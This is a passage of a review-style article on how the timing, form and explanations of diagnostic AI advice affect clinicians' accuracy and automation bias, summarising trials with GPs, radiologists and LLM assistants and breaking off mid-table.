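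The same group then built the early list into software that GPs in London use for patient records. Thirty-four GPs used their usual software to see six actors playing patients. On another day, they saw six other actors with the list, which appeared once they typed in the reason for the visit. Their working diagnoses were correct in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58% with it. With the list, consultations took about as long and the GPs did not order significantly more tests.

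However, every GP used the list in the second session, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement within either session, but they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each successive patient in the first. From the first patient to the sixth, that would multiply the odds by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, which is more than the 1.41 they attribute to the list. The estimate is too imprecise to establish or rule out an effect of practice.

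### How an early list might work

In the English trial, GPs who saw the list early asked no more questions and took no longer than GPs without it. If an early list helps by changing what doctors look for, it may have changed which questions they asked. The GPs' notes on the actors give this idea some support. Without the list, GPs mostly recorded observations that fitted their final diagnosis, but with it they also recorded observations relevant to other diseases. However, the software displayed each listed disease's typical symptoms with boxes to tick, which may partly explain the fuller notes.

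In 2022 the group published three online experiments on how a list might affect diagnosis. They expected it to make physicians less sure of their first idea, and so more willing to ask for more findings, judge them evenly and change their minds. In the first experiment, 194 family physicians diagnosed two short cases, one with a list and one without. As they received more information, their certainty fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the list and by 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

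In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further findings, which the researchers had written to be neutral. Physicians who had seen a list rated these findings as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, by about 0.4 points out of ten. Kostopoulou's earlier experiments found the same distortion in doctors working without software. The list usually included the diagnosis the physician had just given, and the researchers suspected that physicians were using the list as confirmation.

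For the third experiment, the researchers recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. The odds that a physician would change diagnosis were about twice as high as when the list included it. Physicians' certainty also rose most when they saw their own diagnosis listed, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are at best suggestive evidence that a list reinforces a physician's own diagnosis, because the researchers compared samples they had recruited separately, and physicians with the shortened list changed their minds no more often than those with no list. Still, a doctor who already suspects heart failure could easily be reassured by seeing it listed.

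Unlike in the English trial, the physicians in these experiments entered a diagnosis and rated their certainty before they saw the list, which may explain the weak results even though the list came early in the case. Their initial certainty predicted what they did next much better than the list did. In all three experiments, the surer they were at the start, the less often they changed their diagnosis.

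### When the program waits for the full case

In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) report a result that seems to contradict the English trial. They gave 16 written cases to 190 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and practising physicians in Canada. Everyone first read the patient's age, sex and main complaint and listed possible diagnoses. The early group then used Isabel, revised their lists, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised their lists before using Isabel and revising them again.

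Early use added 2.3 diagnoses to the average list, compared with 0.9 for late use. But 30% of the late group's final lists included the correct diagnosis, compared with 25% of the early group's. Both percentages are low because the cases were deliberately hard.

The late group's second list, written after reading the whole case but before using Isabel, included the correct diagnosis 21% of the time. The early group, which finished reading the same material after seeing Isabel's suggestions, reached 25%. Early use therefore seems to have added about four percentage points, close to the six in the English trial. Almost all of the gain came from students, who scored 24% after early use of Isabel and 13% without it. Practising physicians scored 25% in both cases.

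Using the software late then added nine points overall and five for practising physicians. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again, since no group revised its lists a further time without the software.

Two differences between the trials help to explain why late support worked in the Canadian trial but not in the English one. First, Isabel users who waited had more findings to enter, which should have improved its suggestions. Waiting had no such benefit in the English trial because the early list already contained the right answer. Second, the Canadian participants were adding to a list, whereas the English GPs had to abandon a single diagnosis they had just submitted. A doctor can add "pulmonary embolism" to a list without admitting that "heart failure" was wrong. Sibbald and colleagues think this second difference may explain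 the contrasting results.

### Verdicts on an X-ray

Many AI tools give a specific answer instead of a list for the doctor to choose from. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied one that reads X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, such as a sign of disease in the chest, it displayed a confidence score and flagged the finding as present if the score was at least 60%. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each read 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's output.

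Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference met the study's lenient threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07) but not the usual one. The AI flagged findings with a confidence score of 61% but not those with 59%, although the former are hardly more likely to be real. Scoring just above the cutoff rather than just below it raised the probability that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points when the flags were visible from the start, and by 11 points when they came later. Some of the early influence therefore came from the flag itself, beyond the evidence behind it.

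The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers and changed only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They found its help useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Recording an answer first made them less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to benefit from its good advice.

Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care, where an error would be more dangerous. The two groups accepted almost the same share of flags for these findings (67% and 65%), compared with 76% and 65% for less serious ones. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged, so at least some of them were weighing its output and not just copying it.

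These figures are rough because the study had 19 participants, used dog patients and provided no clinical history. But the participants were specialists doing a familiar task, and the results show that seeing the AI's verdict early can change answers in both directions with little effect on average accuracy. Accuracy was 91% when the AI's verdict was shown at once and 90% when it was shown later.

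### Language models before, during and after

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an LLM's suggestions before and after they made their own diagnosis. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six complete written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to rank five diagnoses, propose next steps, and list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale covering the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

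Physicians averaged 85% of the available points in the AI-first group and 82% in the clinician-first group. The clinician-first group had averaged 75% with conventional resources, such as medical websites, before they saw the AI's answer, so part of their improvement could again come from taking a second look. The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more.

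On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of the four available per case. The result is interesting because these parts of the answer most directly affect a patient, but it is one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

Physicians could gain such an advantage by deferring more to the AI, without reasoning any better. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so physicians who followed it more closely would tend to score higher. In the clinician-first group, the system also received the physician's answers before producing its own, and they appear to have influenced its output. A clinician-first workflow that withheld the physician's answers from the AI might therefore do better than this one did. Still, physicians in that group used the AI's advice more than the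 radiologists had. After seeing it, they improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

A smaller comparison reverses the radiologists' pattern. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, an LLM that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis, on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Accuracy was similar, with the final leading diagnosis correct in 48% to 56% of cases in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second.

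Doctors who diagnosed before seeing PULSE's output agreed with it more. The correlation between their answers and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for doctors who saw its output from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice pulls doctors towards the machine's answer, while early advice becomes one source of information among several. They may be right, but the groups were very small, contained different doctors with different experience, and do not appear to have been randomly assigned.

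The doctors' own accuracy is another possible explanation. Junior specialists working alone got the leading diagnosis right in 35% of these cases, compared with 57% for PULSE. Most of them had good reason to reconsider, and they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after reading its output. The radiologists were reading familiar images in which most of the possible findings were absent, and most of their answers were already correct. How much a doctor revises an answer after committing to it probably depends on how doubtful the answer was, much as initial certainty mattered in the experiments with lists.

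An AI can also give its advice while the doctor is still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the consultation and displays a changing list of diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggestions for what to ask or examine next. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to use the assistant in 140 of these consultations.

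Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The physician's first choice was correct in 57% of assisted consultations and 48% of unassisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. Physicians in the unassisted group could not look anything up, which probably enlarged the assistant's benefit. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

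When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for physicians who could not see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. A doctor who agrees with a mistaken AI has therefore not necessarily copied it, since the same misleading symptoms may have led both to the wrong diagnosis.

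The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, while physicians did about eight points worse with it in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues warn against relying on this pattern. They ranked cases by how often unassisted physicians got them right, so a case those physicians happened to solve by luck would count as easy and seem to go worse with help. The study also had no group that received the same advice afterwards, so it supports giving help during a consultation but doesn't show that the timing was responsible for the results.

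### Can the differences in design explain the conflict?

Four of these studies compared early and late advice and published an average result for each:

| Study | Form of advice | Who gathered the facts | Difference in final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English GPs | Unranked list | The doctor | Early ahead by 4 points |
| Sibbald and colleagues | List from Isabel | Supplied in writing | Late ahead by 5 points |
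| Fogliato and colleagues | Flags and confidence scores | Supplied as an image | Early ahead by 1 point |
| Everett and colleagues | Ranked diagnoses | Supplied in writing | Early ahead by 3 points |

The studies measured different things, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared across rows. Only the Isabel difference is statistically significant, and it favours late advice. But the Isabel study compared using the software with little information to using it with a lot. It did not compare AI-first with clinician-first, because both groups wrote down their own diagnoses before using the software. Part of the apparent conflict arises because "early" means different things in different studies.

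Anchoring may depend on whether the AI gives an unranked list or a ranked answer. A list of 17 diseases in random order gives a doctor no particular diagnosis to anchor on, whereas a ranking or a flag recommends an answer. The flags' sharp effect on the radiologists fits this idea. Physicians did slightly better when they saw GPT-4's ranked answers first, which is also consistent with it, since an anchor improves scores when it is usually right. However, the 2022 experiments suggest that even an unranked list can reinforce a diagnosis the doctor already favours. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to see the same suggestions as a list or as a single answer, so the distinction is reasonable but untested.

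There is stronger evidence that early suggestions help more when doctors gather the information themselves than when they read a finished case. An early suggestion can lead our doctor to examine the calf only if the doctor is examining the patient. Early or continuous help improved diagnoses in all four studies where doctors asked their own questions: the English and Greek trials, the one with London actors, and the one in Madrid. When practising physicians in Canada received the whole case in writing, early use of Isabel had no detectable benefit by the end. A complete written case removes the main reason for giving advice early, so trials that use one probably underestimate what early advice can do. The physicians who used GPT-4 first are a partial exception, but they had its full answer to the completed case, not a list produced before they knew the facts.

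The effect of the system's accuracy is possible to estimate from the X-ray study. For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI at once were right 96% of the time when it was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, they were right 62% and 66% of the time. Showing the AI early therefore gained two points when it was right and cost four when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of findings the AI gets right, the average gain from showing it early is

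gain in percentage points = 2*a* − 4(1 − *a*)

The gain is positive when *a* is more than two-thirds. For an AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was across all findings, it would be about 1.6 points. The two-thirds threshold is approximate because the inputs are uncertain by one to four points, and it would differ for a task on which doctors were less accurate alone. Still, the calculation shows how an AI-first workflow can raise average accuracy while making each of the AI's errors more dangerous.

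That average weights all errors equally, but missing a clot in the lung is much worse than missing a strained muscle. A hospital that wanted the highest average score from an accurate system would have some reason to show the AI's answer first. One that mainly feared rare, serious errors might want doctors to record their own diagnosis first, provided they then took the AI's disagreement seriously. The radiologists mostly did not, and neither did the GPs who saw the list late, so requiring doctors to commit first does not by itself ensure that they use the AI's second opinion.

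For our patient, the two predictions conflict less than they seem to. The doctor could see a broad list of dangerous causes of breathlessness before taking her history, then examine her and record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's preferred answer. The list would widen the search, and recording a diagnosis first would preserve an independent judgement. This combination fits the evidence reasonably well, but none of these studies tested it.

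## How clinicians respond when the machine is wrong

Automation bias means following automated output without enough checking, and it can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose a breathless woman has a clot in her lung, but the program suggests heart failure. A doctor who accepts the suggestion and treats her without ordering a scan makes a commission error. If the hospital's software is meant to warn of possible clots but shows no warning, the doctor may never look for one, which is an omission error.

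### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*). In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there.

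*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes a simpler experiment with 80 students, who kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

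Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map showed the correct response. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at a little over 80% when it was 94%. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid (88.7 compared with 83.7), getting about 11 more right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed.

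Researchers have since found both kinds of error in medical tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to alert them than when they had no software.

Omission errors can begin with where a clinician looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked less often and for less time in these cases. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. A doctor who relies on an AI warning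 for blood clots might likewise not examine the calf when no warning appears.

### Bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Clinicians can anchor on information from any source, including a nurse's note. Automation bias concerns advice from a machine and can affect a doctor who has already made a diagnosis. Omission errors can occur even when the machine gives no answer to anchor on. When an AI's wrong answer appears first, both effects may influence the clinician, and most experiments cannot separate them.

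Doctors may not defer to machines any more than to people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Following a usually reliable source is often sensible. If a program is right 95% of the time about something the doctor cannot judge, a doctor who follows it will be wrong in one case out of 20 without having been careless. The amount of checking needed depends on how hard the check is and how bad a mistake would be. Examining a calf for signs of a clot takes seconds and a missed clot can kill, so skipping the examination because of a program's answer would be hard to defend. The students in the flight experiment also had little excuse for not checking, since they had accurate gauges in front of them.

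In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They count reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system would fail this test despite scoring well. The standard is demanding, because a doctor who can't tell correct from incorrect advice may still serve patients best by following an accurate system. But it explains why researchers need to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

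### Counting the answers gained and lost

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of how well people judge AI advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out formally. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept the original answer, counting only cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both would be 1 for a clinician who always judged the advice correctly. Researchers can calculate them only if clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's.

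Take an invented example of 1,000 cases, of which a clinician working alone gets 700 right. The AI is right on 200 of the clinician's 300 errors and wrong on 100 of the 700 successes. The clinician has a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.7. The change in the number of correct diagnoses is

RAIR × (cases where only the AI was right) − (1 − RSR) × (cases where only the clinician was right)

which is 0.6 × 200 − 0.3 × 100, or 120 gained and 30 lost. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so this clinician would have done slightly better by always following it, despite being twice as likely to accept its right answers as its wrong ones. With perfect judgement about when to switch, the clinician would have reached 90%.

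The same formula shows how an AI can make a clinician worse:

| Situation | Only AI right | Only clinician right | RAIR | RSR | Gained | Lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 120 | 30 | 70% to 79% |
| Clinician judges the advice badly | 200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 70% to 68% |
| AI is right only half the time | 100 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60 | 90 | 70% to 67% |
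| Clinician is right 90% of the time alone | 50 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30 | 45 | 90% to 88.5% |

In the last row, the AI is still right 80% of the time and the clinician responds to it as in the original example. The AI does harm because this clinician is more skilled, so there are few errors for it to correct and its wrong advice is more likely to replace a right answer. A program that helps a junior doctor could therefore make a specialist less accurate. With a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.7, the AI does net harm when there are more than twice as many cases where only the clinician was right as cases where only the AI was right.

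In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an LLM that searches medical sources. In 171 cases the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right, and physicians corrected their answers in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their answers in 31 of them, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

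Chanda and colleagues argue that this was not automation bias, which they say would push the RSR towards zero. That seems too lenient, since physicians abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The overall gain was large mainly because the AI alone was right 171 times, while the physician alone was right 48 times. If those counts had been reversed, the same two ratios would have produced about 31 corrections and 61 new errors.

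*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested how advice affected clinicians' choice of antidepressants. Their choices matched those of experts 35.7% of the time without advice, 38.4% with correct advice and 29.9% with incorrect advice. Only the drop with incorrect advice was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the advice would have to be correct about 68% of the time for clinicians to match experts as often as they did without it.

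### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the early benchmark for automation bias in medical AI. In this experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating used to help decide what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

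| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, but the very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced one when it was wrong. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy with a good system might therefore fail to notice how much its senior radiologists contribute. The very experienced group included only five radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right.

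Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. On the researchers' measure of bias, they followed these suggestions more than three times as strongly as very experienced radiologists did. Such errors would tend to cause unnecessary tests, while suggestions that were too low could delay a cancer diagnosis.

The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the higher figure. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done without one.

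*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a study of skin lesions, avoids this problem by recording GPs' answers before and after they saw fictitious AI advice. Correct advice on everyday cases raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. Incorrect advice, on a different set of cases, lowered it by 24 percentage points, yet the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

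### Physicians trained to check the AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow bad advice from an LLM. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

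In the trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (2025), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The registration describes a score much like the one in Everett's trial, which covered physicians' reasoning as well as their answers.

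Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. However, again assuming equal performance on the sound cases, physicians would have scored about 62% for the leading diagnosis in the flawed cases, so many of them either resisted the advice or did not consult it.

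Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in this trial from the AI's errors. Every participant had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial does not show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested nudges as another remedy.

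### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors who diagnose written cases usually have no way to find out that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experience with patients can correct an AI's mistake, in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants. The physicians decided on treatments rather than diagnoses, and they had a chance to discover the AI's error.

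Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, and the drug was equally effective in both groups. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

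| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, but physicians treated "low sensitivity" patients less often than the others. As a result, about five fewer of every 30 "low sensitivity" patients recovered than if they had been treated as often as the others. In the second experiment, physicians gave many patients a drug that did nothing and rated it moderately effective.

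In the first experiment, physicians limited what they could learn by treating about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only about three whose outcomes they could see without the drug. But they could still compare treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate. Chance might have misled an individual physician, but it would not produce a gap of nearly 20 points in the average ratings of more than 100 physicians.

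The ratings in the second experiment may be high partly because some physicians rated how often treated patients recovered, rather than how much the drug improved their chances. Ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This misunderstanding would make the physicians' belief in a useless drug look stronger than it was, but it wouldn't explain why they rated the two groups differently.

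Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, did not know how well the AI had been tested, and had been trained to follow established classifications. Deference is much harder to defend after 60 outcomes that don't support it than it is for the first patient. Yet at the end of the first experiment, the physicians still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it as less reliable were no less influenced by its labels, much as the students followed a flight aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

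The experiments don't show that coming from an AI made the labels influential. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the classification as AI-based. Feedback from real patients would also be much slower and messier than feedback from the patients in the experiments, which would make a mistaken classification harder to detect.

### From susceptibility to harm

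Planting errors gives researchers control. They can decide which cases carry bad advice and, as in Qazi's trial, randomly assign who receives it, so they can attribute a fall in accuracy to the advice. The result is a measure of susceptibility, meaning how much wrong advice affects a doctor who gets it. To estimate harm in a hospital, one also needs to know how often the system is wrong:

extra errors per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × share of advice that is wrong × fall in accuracy when it is wrong

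If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, as it did for the GPs, a system that is wrong 30% of the time causes 72 extra errors per 1,000 cases, and one that is wrong 3% of the time causes about seven. Correct advice may prevent errors in the remaining cases, so neither figure is the net effect.

Sánchez considers the error rate in the mammography experiment, where 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong, far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Missed cancers are far rarer in practice, but false alarms can be as common as the planted errors. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of AI on real screening mammograms. Missed cancers ranged from 0.02% to 0.12%, while false alarms ranged from 11% at a stricter setting to about 72% at a very sensitive one.

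The calculation also assumes that doctors are equally susceptible however often the system errs, which is unlikely. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are busy with several tasks. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results may check the next one less carefully than a study participant who has just seen several wrong ones. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore underestimate susceptibility to rare ones.

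Doctors' responses also depend on how plausible the wrong suggestion is. The breathless woman already has heart failure, so a doctor could easily accept a wrong suggestion of heart failure but would probably reject one of malaria. Researchers choose how plausible to make the errors they plant, and they may plant them in cases that doctors would otherwise get right. A real system is more likely to err in misleading cases, where doctors also go wrong without help, as they often did in the Madrid consultations. Real errors may therefore mislead fewer doctors who would otherwise have been right, but they may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

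Doctors may also behave differently when no patient can be hurt. *Do as AI say*, an experiment with eight cases, acknowledges that its web-based format could not fully capture the risk of real decisions. Doctors might check more carefully when a patient could die, but they have less time to do so in a crowded emergency department.

Studies of naturally occurring errors avoid some of these problems. *Black Box Warning* describes one in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. Clinicians may have rejected the other errors because they could check the recordings themselves.

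## How explanations and citations affect deference

A clinician who doubts a program's reading of a heart recording can look at the recording. Most diagnostic answers are harder to check, and developers hope giving reasons will help. If a program answers "heart failure" for a breathless woman and lists its reasons, her doctor might notice that none of them makes a clot less likely. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

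Explanations can help a doctor judge whether to accept a program's answer only if the stated reasons reflect what produced the answer and the doctor has time to check them. Explanations for wrong answers also have to look different from explanations for right ones. If a doctor finds 90% of explanations convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is no evidence that the answer is right, although it may make the doctor feel surer. Suppose instead that the doctor is convinced by 90% of explanations for right answers but only 30% of those for wrong ones, and that the program is right 80% of the time. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the answer is right to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 36%.

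Few studies have measured whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong answers. In the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known early test, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients in respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI rated the likelihood of each disease from the patient's X-ray. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model.

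Some of the ratings came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

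Clinicians were right 73% of the time without the AI, and the biased models lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. The heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a full recovery of the lost accuracy.

This failure occurred even though the heatmaps accurately showed the bias and looked odd. Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, explains that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows where a model found something useful, but not what it found there. Clinicians may also have learned to ignore strange patterns, because such maps are often noisy and can change a lot after a slight change to the image, as the 2026 review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer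 Detection Using Computer Vision* warns.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked unaided the first time, with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category the second, and with both the category and a heatmap the third. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

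When radiologists saw an altered suggestion before answering, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (18%) with one. When they answered first, they changed a correct rating to match the altered suggestion in 34% of readings without a heatmap and 17% with one. The two least experienced radiologists improved most with a heatmap when the AI's suggestion came first, and their error rate fell from 42% to 20%. The most experienced pair still erred in about one in six altered cases.

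Heatmaps may suit breast radiologists better than hospital generalists, because radiologists can judge the highlighted tissue for themselves. But the radiologists always did the heatmap reading last, after they had seen every mammogram twice and received many wrong suggestions. Familiarity with the mammograms or growing suspicion of the suggestions could explain some of the improvement.

The way the researchers made the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. They changed the AI's category after it had assessed the image. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, radiologists saw a wrong category beside a heatmap for a different answer and could have noticed the mismatch. When a real system errs, the same faulty computation produces both the answer and the heatmap, as in Jabbour's biased models. The Milan result is therefore encouraging about specialists but weak evidence that heatmaps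 expose real errors.

### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

LLMs can explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting an LLM's answer. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of the three formats or to a control group without an LLM. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, for 2,020 assessments in total. GPT-4 wrote the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

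| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
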